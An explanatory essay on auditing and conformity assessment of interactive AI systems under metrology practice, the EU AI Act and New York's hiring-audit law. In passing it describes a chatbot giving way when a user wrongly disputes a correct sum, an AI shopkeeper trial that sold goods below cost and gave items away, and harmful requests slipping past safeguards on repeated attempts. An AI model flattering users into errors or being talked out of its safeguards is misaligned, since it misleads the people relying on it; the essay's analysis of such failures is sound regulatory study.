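# Audit and conformity assessment of AI systems whose behaviour depends on user interaction

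## What conformity assessment is and what it takes for granted

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets written requirements. Toy makers go through it before they sell their toys, laboratories do it for voltmeters and waste water samples, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which maintain the field's vocabulary, define it in *Conformity assessment* (2020) as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", with a note that the process can also end by demonstrating that they are not. The EU defines it as demonstrating whether a product meets the requirements, which allows for either outcome in the definition itself. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*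 (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the EU definition to a regulation of 2008.

The vocabulary of conformity assessment began as a handful of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods and later grew to cover services, data, designs and people. It fits chatbots, tutoring programs, software agents and recommender systems less well than it fits a kettle, which boils water the same way whoever fills it. What a chatbot writes next depends on what its user has just typed, and what the user types depends on what the chatbot wrote before.

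### From requirement to certificate

Assessment starts from a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as a stated need or expectation, detailed or general. For a toy sold in the United States for children under three, one such need is that the child should not choke on it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency in charge, has turned that need into a physical test. CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling* describes a cylinder about the size of a young child's fully expanded throat. Any toy or piece of a toy that fits wholly inside the cylinder, in any orientation and without squeezing, is a small part, and the agency bans toys for under-threes that present a choking hazard because of small parts. Assessors can apply this test without having to agree on what "safe for babies" means. The ban still has gaps, since it exempts balloons even though the agency makes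 sellers label them as a choking hazard.

The assessment covers the toy as designed and manufactured. Drop tests can damage a toy, so the maker submits a sample instead of testing every unit it sells. For the repeat tests that follow the first certificate, CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification Regarding Representative Samples* (2012) requires the samples to be representative. Inferring that the untested units would perform like the tested ones is fairly safe when both come out of the same mould.

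The next element is the test method. For toys meant for children of 18 months or less, the US regulation *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles* (eCFR) prescribes ten drops from 4.5 feet, give or take half an inch, onto a specified vinyl tile over concrete. Testers drop the toy in random orientation and examine it after each drop. To simulate a bite, they also put small toys between two metal plates that close with a force of 25 pounds. They twist any part that a child can grip, then pull it with a force of 10 pounds. The stated aim is to simulate "normal and reasonably foreseeable use, damage, or abuse".

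The result may be a plain observation (a wheel came off, and it fits the cylinder) or a number. Numbers bring uncertainty with them. In OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, an item conforms if the true value of the property lies within the permitted interval. A laboratory never sees the true value, only a reading. Suppose a rule caps some metal in the toy's paint at T = 100 units, the laboratory reads y = 98, and the standard uncertainty of the reading, expressed as a standard deviation, is u = 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the laboratory knows nothing else about the paint, the probability that the paint is within the limit is

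Φ((T − y) / u) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reading of exactly 100 would give 0.5.

Deciding whether a toy passes then requires a decision rule. Under "simple acceptance", a reading of 98 passes, whatever u is. Under a rule with a guard band, the laboratory accepts only readings some distance inside the limit. With a band of 1.645u, the highest reading it accepted would be about 96.7, and each toy it passed would have at most a 5% chance of being over the limit. Under TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity*, the testing company uses simple acceptance by default and leaves the uncertainty out of the test report. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, has an appendix explaining why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. The choice of rule determines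 whether the buyer or the maker carries the risk of a wrong verdict, but nobody can quantify that risk without knowing u.

The statement of conformity follows the decision. For a toy, this is the Children's Product Certificate. A federal rule, reprinted by the importers' site CustomsMobile, requires a maker whose sample fails to find out why and act on it before certifying anything, even if other samples passed. After the statement is issued, the assessor repeats the assessment systematically to keep it valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. The body that issued the statement can also suspend or withdraw it. For toys, CPSC's *Periodic Testing* sets the longest gap between tests at one, two or three years, depending on how the maker controls production.

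### Who assesses, and by what means

People outside the field use testing, inspection, audit and certification almost interchangeably. ISO/IEC keep them apart:

- Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object according to a procedure. Dropping the toy ten times is testing.
- Inspection examines the object and determines whether it conforms, and where the requirement is a general one the inspector may rely on professional judgement.
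- An audit gathers information about the object and evaluates objectively how far it meets requirements that the auditor knew beforehand. The object can be a product, but also a process or a company's management system, such as the way a toy factory controls its paint purchases.
- Certification is the formal statement by a third party that the object meets the requirements. It generates no evidence of its own.

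Conformity assessment is classed as first-, second- or third-party according to the assessor's interest in the object being assessed. An assessment by the provider is first-party, even if the provider hires a consultant to do the work and controls it. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser, a consumer organisation or, in some cases, a regulator acting for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. A provider's attestation about its own product is called a declaration, and only a third party's attestation counts as certification.

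By these definitions, the toy's certificate is misnamed. CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* calls for third-party testing by a laboratory that the agency has accepted, but the maker or importer then signs the certificate, which makes it a declaration. Jacobs and colleagues describe a similar division in the EU AI Act, under which some providers assess themselves and others must use an outside body.

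ISO and IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A record of a chatbot's answers during a test can directly support verification. Buyers and regulators mostly want validation, and they need assumptions to get from test results to a claim about future use.

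### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement scientists distinguish two senses of "getting the same result again". Both are based on precision, which the International Association of Geoanalysts, following the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines as the closeness of agreement between values from repeated measurements on the same or similar objects. Laboratories usually express it as a standard deviation. A precise instrument can still be inaccurate, like a scale that reads two grams heavy every time.

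The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains that vocabulary. JCGM's *measurement repeatability* defines repeatability as precision under repeatability conditions. According to JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, these are the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the measurements repeated over a short period. JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. Because "different" can mean many things, JCGM advises that a specification should list, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

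A simple model, standard in trials that compare laboratories, shows how the two relate. Write a single result as

result = μ + B + e,

where μ is the overall mean, B is the laboratory's own bias, with variance σ_L² across laboratories, and e is the scatter from run to run within one laboratory, with variance σ_r². The repeatability variance is σ_r². The reproducibility variance is σ_L² + σ_r², so it can never be the smaller of the two. If one laboratory averages n runs, the variance of its average is σ_L² + σ_r²/n. More runs wear down the scatter and leave the bias where it was. A tester who repeats a chatbot test a thousand times through one set-up learns a great deal about e and nothing about B.

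A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can still give repeatable scores, provided the scatter is small compared with the margin the decision needs. Verdicts such as "harmful" or "harmless" need a different measure, because categories have no standard deviation. One candidate is test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same test item give the same verdict. If an item fails with probability p on each run, independently, the agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.1 and 50% when p is 0.5. Metrologists are moving in this direction too. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, adds a chapter on properties that have no magnitude and includes a term for the uncertainty of such classifications.

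### The fixed object, the repeatable test and the fixed input population

The toy's certificate is worth something because three things hold in the background, and the procedure mostly takes them for granted.

One assumption is that the object is fixed, so that the toy in the shop is the same as the toy tested in the laboratory for as long as the certificate runs. Both the statistics and the law depend on this. The procedures in ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) apply to a property that can be represented by "an essentially unique true value". In US law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material change* (2012) requires a maker to submit new samples and issue a new certificate after changing the design, the manufacturing process or the source of a component in a way that could affect compliance. Copies of a program are identical, which two toys never quite are, but a provider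 can replace the program overnight for every user at once. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that within a year ChatGPT went from one underlying model to another and then gained image input and image generation. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from the standards body ETSI, responds to a similar concern by proposing continuous checks to address the limits of audits at a single point in time.

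The procedure also assumes that the test is repeatable. Many of the toy regulation's detailed requirements help make it so, such as the half-inch tolerance, the specified tile, and the rule that the toy must come to rest between drops. When the specification changed to an asbestos-free tile, the regulation recorded that the new surface gives the same impact results as the old one. Earlier tests can also affect later ones, since a part that has been twisted may come off more easily when pulled. The regulation therefore fixes the order, and the tester pulls the same toy that has already gone through the twisting test. The test remains repeatable despite this dependence on history because the sequence is short and the tester controls all of it.

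Finally, the procedure assumes a fixed input population, meaning all the inputs the product will meet in use and how often each occurs. For a toy, these are the drops, bites and tugs of small children. No laboratory has rigorously sampled them. STC's *Abuse Test Parameters for Physical and Mechanical Test* shows that drop tests differ between jurisdictions. Europe requires five drops from 85 centimetres at the most onerous angle, while Australia and China require ten from about 138 centimetres. The test inputs are therefore a convention, which works well enough because babies treat toys in much the same way whatever the brand, and continue to do so. The US test dates from 1975, and the CPSC last amended it in 1991.

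If any of the three fails, the other two become harder to check. For instance, if an object changes between two runs, the tester cannot tell whether a difference in the results comes from the object or from random variation in the test.

### Systems whose inputs depend on their outputs

An interaction-dependent system is an AI system whose output depends on earlier exchanges with a user, on stored data about that user, or on how users have reacted to it. A little notation makes the difference from a toy exact. Let xₜ be the user's message at turn t and yₜ the system's reply. Let hₜ be the conversation so far, up to and including xₜ. Let m be the stored memory about this user, s the hidden instructions that the provider places before the conversation, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The system draws its reply from a probability distribution P:

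yₜ ∼ P( · | hₜ, m, s; θ).

The user, whose habits, aims and beliefs the letter u stands for, then writes the next message, which depends on that reply:

xₜ₊₁ ∼ Q( · | hₜ, yₜ; u).

An image classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions, by contrast, does not influence which photographs it receives. It takes a photograph x from a population D and outputs f(x), and D does not depend on f. A laboratory can therefore collect one set of photographs and use it to test both this year's classifier and next year's.

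In a conversation, P affects the inputs from the second message on. Suppose a tutoring system answers a pupil's first question with a hint 80% of the time and with the full solution otherwise. Of the pupils who get a hint, 90% reply with their own attempt, compared with 10% of those who get the solution. Attempts then make up 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of second messages. Now the provider releases a version that gives hints only 20% of the time. The pupils and their habits stay the same, but the share of attempts falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A test set of second messages collected from the old version therefore misrepresents the messages the new version will receive.

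### Four routes of dependence

Interaction can affect a system's behaviour through the conversation h, the memory m, the parameters θ or the user u. Each route weakens different assumptions, so each needs different remedies.

Within a conversation, the user affects the system's behaviour through h. For example, a user tells a chatbot that its correct sum is wrong, the chatbot gives way, and the user bases the next three questions on the wrong figure. This makes it harder to assume a fixed input population, for the reason given in the tutoring example, and harder to assume a repeatable test. To repeat turn six, a tester has to recreate the five turns before it, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. The toy regulation's solution is to fix the order of events, but a tester can do that here only by scripting the user's messages, which may then no longer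 fit the system's replies.

Across sessions, the system's behaviour depends on earlier interactions through m. For example, a user mentions in March that she is trying to lose weight. When she asks for dinner ideas in April, the system suggests low-calorie ones, although she hasn't raised the subject again. This mainly challenges the assumption that the object being assessed is fixed. Two people who use the same version of the same product face different systems, and a tester's new account, with nothing in memory, may resemble neither. Testing can also change the system being tested, because if the first run leaves something in memory, the second starts from a different state unless the tester clears it.

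A provider may also retrain the system on its users' reactions, which changes θ. For example, a video service may update its recommender every night on the day's clicks, or a developer may train the next release of a chatbot on the replies that users rated highly. After the update, the system no longer uses the parameters that the laboratory tested. This again violates the assumption that the assessed object is fixed, but the change reaches every user, including those who never clicked or rated anything, and its direction depends on what users happened to reward.

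Finally, users change their behaviour, which shifts u even though the provider has changed nothing. For example, pupils discover that the tutoring system gives the full solution after a third "I don't know", and many of them start typing it three times. Repeating the original test would not reveal this shift in inputs, because every old test item still gives its old result. The same kind of shift can affect systems that don't depend on interaction. Senders of junk mail reword their messages to get past a spam filter, which is a plain classifier with no memory of individual users. The contrast with the image classifier therefore holds only while the people who supply the images have no reason to react to its classifications.

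## What AI law and official testing guidance require

The EU's AI Act regulates software with the same procedure that toy makers follow. Most of the work falls to the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name. A school or employer that uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set their start at 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

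### Which interactive systems count as high-risk

A provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk, because nearly all the testing duties depend on that classification. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education and employment. Article 6(1), reprinted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, where the product needs third-party assessment.

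Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this purpose "the only relevant determinant". Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and how strongly the system reacts to its users does not affect its classification. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act* (2026).

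Annex III covers systems meant to assess what pupils have learned, even when the results are used "to steer the learning process" (quoted in Limante, 2026, *AI in Education*). Read literally, that could include any tutoring system that chooses the next exercise based on the last answer. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives narrower examples. A learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit is high-risk if teachers use the reports when they set grades. A language app that pupils choose for themselves and that leads to no credential is not high-risk, and neither is a learning companion for pupils with dyslexia or ADHD, although it adjusts material, pace and format to each child in real time. The companion probably depends more on interaction than the learning assistant does, but nobody uses its output to grade pupils.

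A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them falls under the employment heading, since the European Commission's *Employment* page covers systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The provider can claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a human has already finished, or detects patterns in past decisions. A chatbot that only books interview slots might qualify. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted, and a chatbot that rates applicants' character or skills would probably be profiling them.

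A medical AI assistant is usually classed as high-risk through the product rules. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, AI used solely for convenience or for user assistance unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health still is. A chatbot that explains an infusion pump's menus is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that tells the nurse what rate to set probably is.

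Most general chatbots are not classed as high-risk because their providers do not list any Annex III use as an intended purpose. A teacher might still paste essays into one and ask for marks. If a company turns the chatbot into a grading product, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must give it documentation, information about known failure modes and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

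Software agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision, are subject to the same rules as other AI systems. The European Commission would judge several linked agents as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose. This would stop a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring tool into modules that each look harmless. It would also make the system under assessment larger and harder to keep unchanged.

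### Testing against thresholds set in advance

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and test it. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must ensure that such systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before release at the latest.

The word "probabilistic" in Article 9 allows a provider to set a tolerable error rate, which a tutoring chatbot can meet even if it words its answers differently every time. The article therefore does not require a test item to give the same result twice. But an error rate has to be measured over some set of inputs, and the act does not define that set beyond the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Neither specifies how often each kind of input occurs.

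Suppose a provider decides that at most 2% of its tutor's replies may contain a mathematical error, and wants 95% confidence in the result. It finds 12 errors in 1,000 replies. If the replies are independent, the upper confidence limit is about 1.9%, and the tutor passes. But suppose the replies came from 100 conversations of ten replies each, and one mistake tends to lead to another. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of

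1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

The 1,000 replies then carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. The upper limit rises to about 2.7%, so the same tutor with the same 12 errors fails. Under Article 9, the provider chooses the metric and the threshold, and also the calculation, because the article does not specify one.

Harmonised standards could settle such choices. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are writing these standards but are behind schedule. The European Union cited "the delayed preparation of standards" and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It also told the Commission to request further standards that would let a provider comply simultaneously with the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices.

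Article 9 comes closest to recognising interaction where it allows testing in real-world conditions, with inputs from people who are reacting to the system. The provider may skip these tests. The article also allows for the system to change, describing risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life, into which the provider feeds data from actual use. It sets no interval for repeating the tests, whereas the American toy rules set a maximum of one to three years.

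### Data suited to the setting of use

*Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires systems trained on data to use training, validation and testing data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. If a system is not trained on data, these duties apply only to its test data.

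This is the act's clearest assumption of a fixed input population. A data set is a stored list, and "representative" means representative of something that exists before the test. The assumption holds for the image classifier in the previous section, because the provider can collect photographs of skin lesions from the clinics that will use it. For the tutor, it holds only for first messages. From the second message on, the behavioural setting includes the tutor's own behaviour, so data collected from one version may not represent conversations with the next, as in the earlier example of the tutor that gave fewer hints.

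Article 10 partly addresses this feedback loop by requiring providers to look for biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Because the clause is limited to bias, it would not obviously cover a loop that makes every pupil lazier to the same degree, which would distort the test data just as badly. Two more general duties might cover it. Providers must also state what they assume the data represent and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. A careful provider could record that its test conversations are valid only for the version of the system that produced them. However, nothing in the article requires an assessor to reject the data if the provider fails to recognise this limit.

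### Accuracy, robustness and feedback loops

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

A single declared accuracy figure suits a system that behaves the same way for every user. Suppose an AI tutor is right in 85% of its replies to a pupil's objection and 95% of its other replies. Its overall accuracy is 94% if one reply in ten follows an objection, but 91% in a class where four in ten do. The provider could correctly declare either figure. Article 15 would allow it to publish the 85% and 95% rates separately, which would be more useful to a school, but does not require it to.

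Other parts of the article deal with interaction directly. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those "due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must also eliminate or reduce "the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)". The feedback-loop requirement covers one of the four routes of dependence set out earlier, retraining on users' reactions. It does not cover what happens within one conversation, or pupils who learn to game the tutor, unless the system also learns. Whether it covers stored memory is less clear, because a recital of the act describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a tutor that remembers a pupil's weak spots arguably does that without any change to its model.

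Legal scholars have found Article 15 hard to apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions of performance and identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls accuracy, consistency and robustness conceptually ill-suited to measuring the performance of agents, though it considers robustness the closest to the real worry. Under Article 15, the European Commission must encourage the development of measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities among others. The article does not set the methods itself.

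### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of an AI tutor or hiring interviewer assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control", with no notified body involved, for every Annex III area except biometrics. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reprints the steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies, then examines its technical documentation and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. In ISO/IEC's terms, the outcome is a first-party declaration, so a tutoring system assessed this way is "certified" only in a loose sense.

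A provider of biometric systems can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. A lack of standards can therefore require a face-recognition provider to use an outside assessor, while a tutoring provider still assesses itself, against thresholds it has also had to set for itself. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other areas after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

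Providers of medical AI assistants follow the procedure in medical-device law, with the requirements of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) added. That procedure often involves a notified body, but a manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards can still self-assess if the standards also cover the AI requirements. Annex VII of the Act lets notified bodies run adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. Under the same annex, they also review changes to the provider's quality management system, as the excerpt on Springlex shows.

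Few assessors have experience with interactive systems. Under the 2026 regulation, each notified body must now at least apply for designation under codes that describe the technology it can assess, which makes its competence visible. Generative AI has a code, as do systems that learn from their environment, while agents share one with "other emerging AI technologies". Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is in charge of any third-party assessment before release and passes the work to notified bodies. Exceptions include AI in regulated products.

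### Changes that require a new assessment

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The requirement applies even if the provider never sells the changed system to anyone new. It resembles the American rule on material changes to toys.

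Under the act, changes to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, are not a substantial modification if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which the Dresden firm DATUREX reprints, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time. It also says that a change of operating system or software architecture, for example, can make a system new. US medical-device regulation has a similar provision for change plans that manufacturers submit in advance.

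Under the exemption, the provider describes a permitted set of parameters and shows that the system meets the requirements anywhere in that set, rather than only at a single setting θ₀. A video service that updates its recommender every night could set bounds on several measured properties and return to the previous night's version whenever an update crosses one. This works only if the bounded properties are the ones that matter. Users' clicks may change the recommender in a way that nobody thought to bound, and the provider's documentation would still be in order.

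High-risk systems released before the new start dates come under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that further units of the same type and model may go on sale without extra certification, provided that the design stays the same. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The wording about units fits toys or scanners better than a hosted tutoring system, which has one unit that its provider may alter every week. Any of those changes would bring the system under the act if it significantly altered the design.

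### A tutoring system that gains memory and then a new model

Suppose a provider releases a tutoring system in January 2028. The system writes end-of-unit reports that teachers use for grades, so it is high-risk. The provider assesses it under internal control and requires the system's grades to match those of experienced teachers in at least 90% of cases. They match in 92%.

In September the company adds memory, so the tutor now stores notes on each pupil and consults them when it writes the next report. The underlying model and intended purpose stay the same. Whether this is a substantial modification depends first on the January documents. If they described the memory function and the provider assessed it then, the change was planned. Otherwise, the provider has to test whether memory affects compliance.

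Say it tests with 1,000 pupils' records. For the 800 pupils without a history of low marks, agreement with teachers rises to 95%. For the 200 with such a history it falls to 83%, because the tutor now expects poor work from them. The overall figure is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 83% = 92.6%,

slightly better than in January and well above the threshold. A provider that looked only at its headline metric would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The duties to examine data for bias and to perform consistently point the other way, and on these numbers the stronger reading is that compliance is affected and a new assessment is due. A tester who opened a new account, with nothing in memory, would miss the problem altogether.

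After that, the memories keep changing, so by Christmas each pupil has a slightly different tutor. The sensible reading is that the provider assesses the memory mechanism and treats the notes as part of normal operation, since demanding a new assessment for every stored note would be absurd. The provider then needs evidence across the range of notes the mechanism can produce, including long and unflattering ones. If stored memory counts as learning, the provider needs much the same evidence to qualify for the exemption. If it doesn't, the provider has to argue that the notes were foreseen in the initial assessment.

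In the spring the company replaces the underlying model with a newer one from an outside supplier. The tutor's purpose is unchanged, and it looks the same to pupils. The exemption for learning systems does not apply, because the change did not result from the tutor's own learning. Even if the company had written in January that it planned to change models, it could not have tested one that did not yet exist. Replacing the component that produces every reply is also hard to distinguish from changing the software architecture. The replacement is very probably a substantial modification, and the January results provide little evidence about the new system.

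The company knows about this replacement, but a supplier might also alter a model without changing its name. The act addresses this by requiring the provider and supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The clause does not explicitly include advance notice of changes, so a prudent tutoring company would ask for it. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen the information gap between model suppliers, system providers and deployers.

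At each step, the company itself decides whether a change is substantial. If it decides that the change is substantial, it must complete a new assessment. Authorities can challenge the decision later if they learn of the change.

### Monitoring and the charge that the act assumes stable systems

Gardhouse and colleagues make the broader criticism that the act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay relatively stable, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility among well-defined human roles. They accept that these assumptions may be workable for conventional AI but find them brittle for agents.

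Their opening example is a trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the same system in its office, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. One trial at each site is too little to estimate how often such failures happen, but the trials show how a good result with one group of users can fail to carry over to another when the users are experimenting with the system.

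The criticism that the EU AI Act assumes stable risks goes too far as a claim about the text. The text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance". Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems. The Commission's *Recital 155* page presents monitoring as key to addressing the risks from systems that continue to learn after release. Lawmakers would have had no reason to include these provisions if they had assumed that risks stay the same.

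The claim is stronger when limited to procedure. Article 72 sets no measurement interval and no level of deterioration at which a provider must retest. The monitoring data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and a school may have little to offer beyond complaints. The Commission must give providers guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The 2026 regulation removed its power to impose a binding template, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. ETSI's proposal for continuous auditing is meant to supply the missing thresholds. Under the act alone, the assessment at release determines conformity, and later data change that result only if somebody decides they should.

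The point about boundaries also still applies in a different form, because many agents never enter the high-risk class, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge. Providers of those agents don't have to do the pre-release tests or the monitoring. An agent that does someone's shopping could behave as oddly as the vending machine did, and none of these articles would apply.

### A ban that depends on a reproducible outcome

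One new provision applies to general chatbots and image generators whether or not they are high-risk. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For a system not made for that purpose, the ban applies only if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

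The European Union did not define "reproducible", and the definition matters a great deal for a system that draws its output at random. Suppose a request gets past the safeguards once in 50 attempts. A tester who tries it once will most likely see a refusal, while one who tries it 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. The system is outside the ban if "reproducible" means that the same request usually works, but inside it if the word means that a persistent user can get the result repeatedly, unless the safeguards are adequate. The regulation's recital supports the broader reading to some extent, since under it, safeguards are judged partly by whether they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such output, and foreseeable attempts to get round them are taken into account.

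### Model evaluations under the general-purpose AI code

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and agents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, calls for evaluations with high internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity is how well results predict the model's behaviour outside the test, including whether results from scripted conversations hold in real ones.

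The code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same inputs, computer code and evaluation conditions, so that other people can check the work. Metrologists would call most of that repeatability, because they expect a reproducibility study to vary the conditions. A provider could meet the code's definition and still not know whether a different set-up would change the result. The evaluations also test models, whereas a pupil's stored notes and a school's hidden instructions are part of the system built on top of the model.

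In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly limited its January 2026 draft guidance, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, to automated benchmarks. In these, a program gives the model prepared tasks and scores the results. The tasks can run over many turns, but no person reacts to what the model writes.

### New York City's audit of hiring tools

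New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's hiring decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if it has been audited within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. An AI interviewer that scores applicants could therefore need an outside audit in New York but only an assessment by its own provider in the EU.

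The auditor calculates an impact ratio for categories of sex, race and ethnicity, and for their combinations. It is the selection rate of one category divided by that of the category selected most often. Suppose the interviewer passes 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

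Auditors normally use historical data on the outcomes for real applicants. They need not repeat any interviews or list what applicants might say, because the conversations have already affected who passed. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, auditors may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain where it came from.

Historical data also show only how the system behaved in the past. If the provider replaced the interviewer's model in March, an audit in April would rely almost entirely on data from the old model. Applicants also respond differently once advice on how to answer the bot starts to circulate. The impact ratio measures only differences between groups, so an interviewer that rated everyone at random would have a ratio close to 1.

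## Sampling from a fixed population of inputs

The AI Act requires providers to test against thresholds but does not specify how to draw the test inputs. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), written while the act was still a draft, gives the most complete proposal for drawing them. It proposes certifying AI systems roughly the way regulators approve medicines, through a trial on a random sample.

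### A defined population, a threshold and a random sample

The argument for sampling is that inspecting a neural network's design reveals little about how it will behave. A programmer can explain a hand-written function and, in the ideal case, prove it correct, but nobody can work out from a network's billions of parameters how it will treat a new input. The network may get an input wrong even when that input lies between three or four others that it handles well. The remaining option is to draw inputs at random from the intended use, count the failures and infer the failure rate in future use.

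Under the proposal, the provider defines a "technical distribution", meaning the population of inputs the system is for. Nobody can write down a probability for every possible photograph or sentence, so the definition is a written procedure for collecting one random sample at a time. For an X-ray classifier, the procedure would specify the machine, the patients and how they should be positioned. Engineers who did not build the system should all understand the procedure the same way. The provider also derives minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis. A tester then follows the procedure to collect independent samples and runs the finished system on them.

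TÜV AUSTRIA, the Viennese testing company where Doms works, sells certificates based on this method, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's current version and gives an example of the final step. A classifier must be at least 90% accurate, and it scores 94% in the test. With 100 samples, a classifier whose true accuracy was only 90% would do this well about 12% of the time, so the company would not certify the tested classifier. With 200 samples, the figure drops to about 3%, and the tested classifier passes.

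An assessor can use this method without a theory of how the network works. Another laboratory can repeat the test with new samples, because only the sampling procedure is fixed. The method also gives meaning to the act's phrase "sufficiently representative", which Nessler and colleagues call meaningless for a test set not drawn at random after training.

### Fresh samples and NIST's blind data

Nessler and colleagues reject an official test set that every product must pass. Once a pass is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about the stored questions will reach the training process, through copied data or engineers' memories. They accept fixed benchmarks in research, where the aim is to compare training methods, but a certificate has to provide information about one product in the real world.

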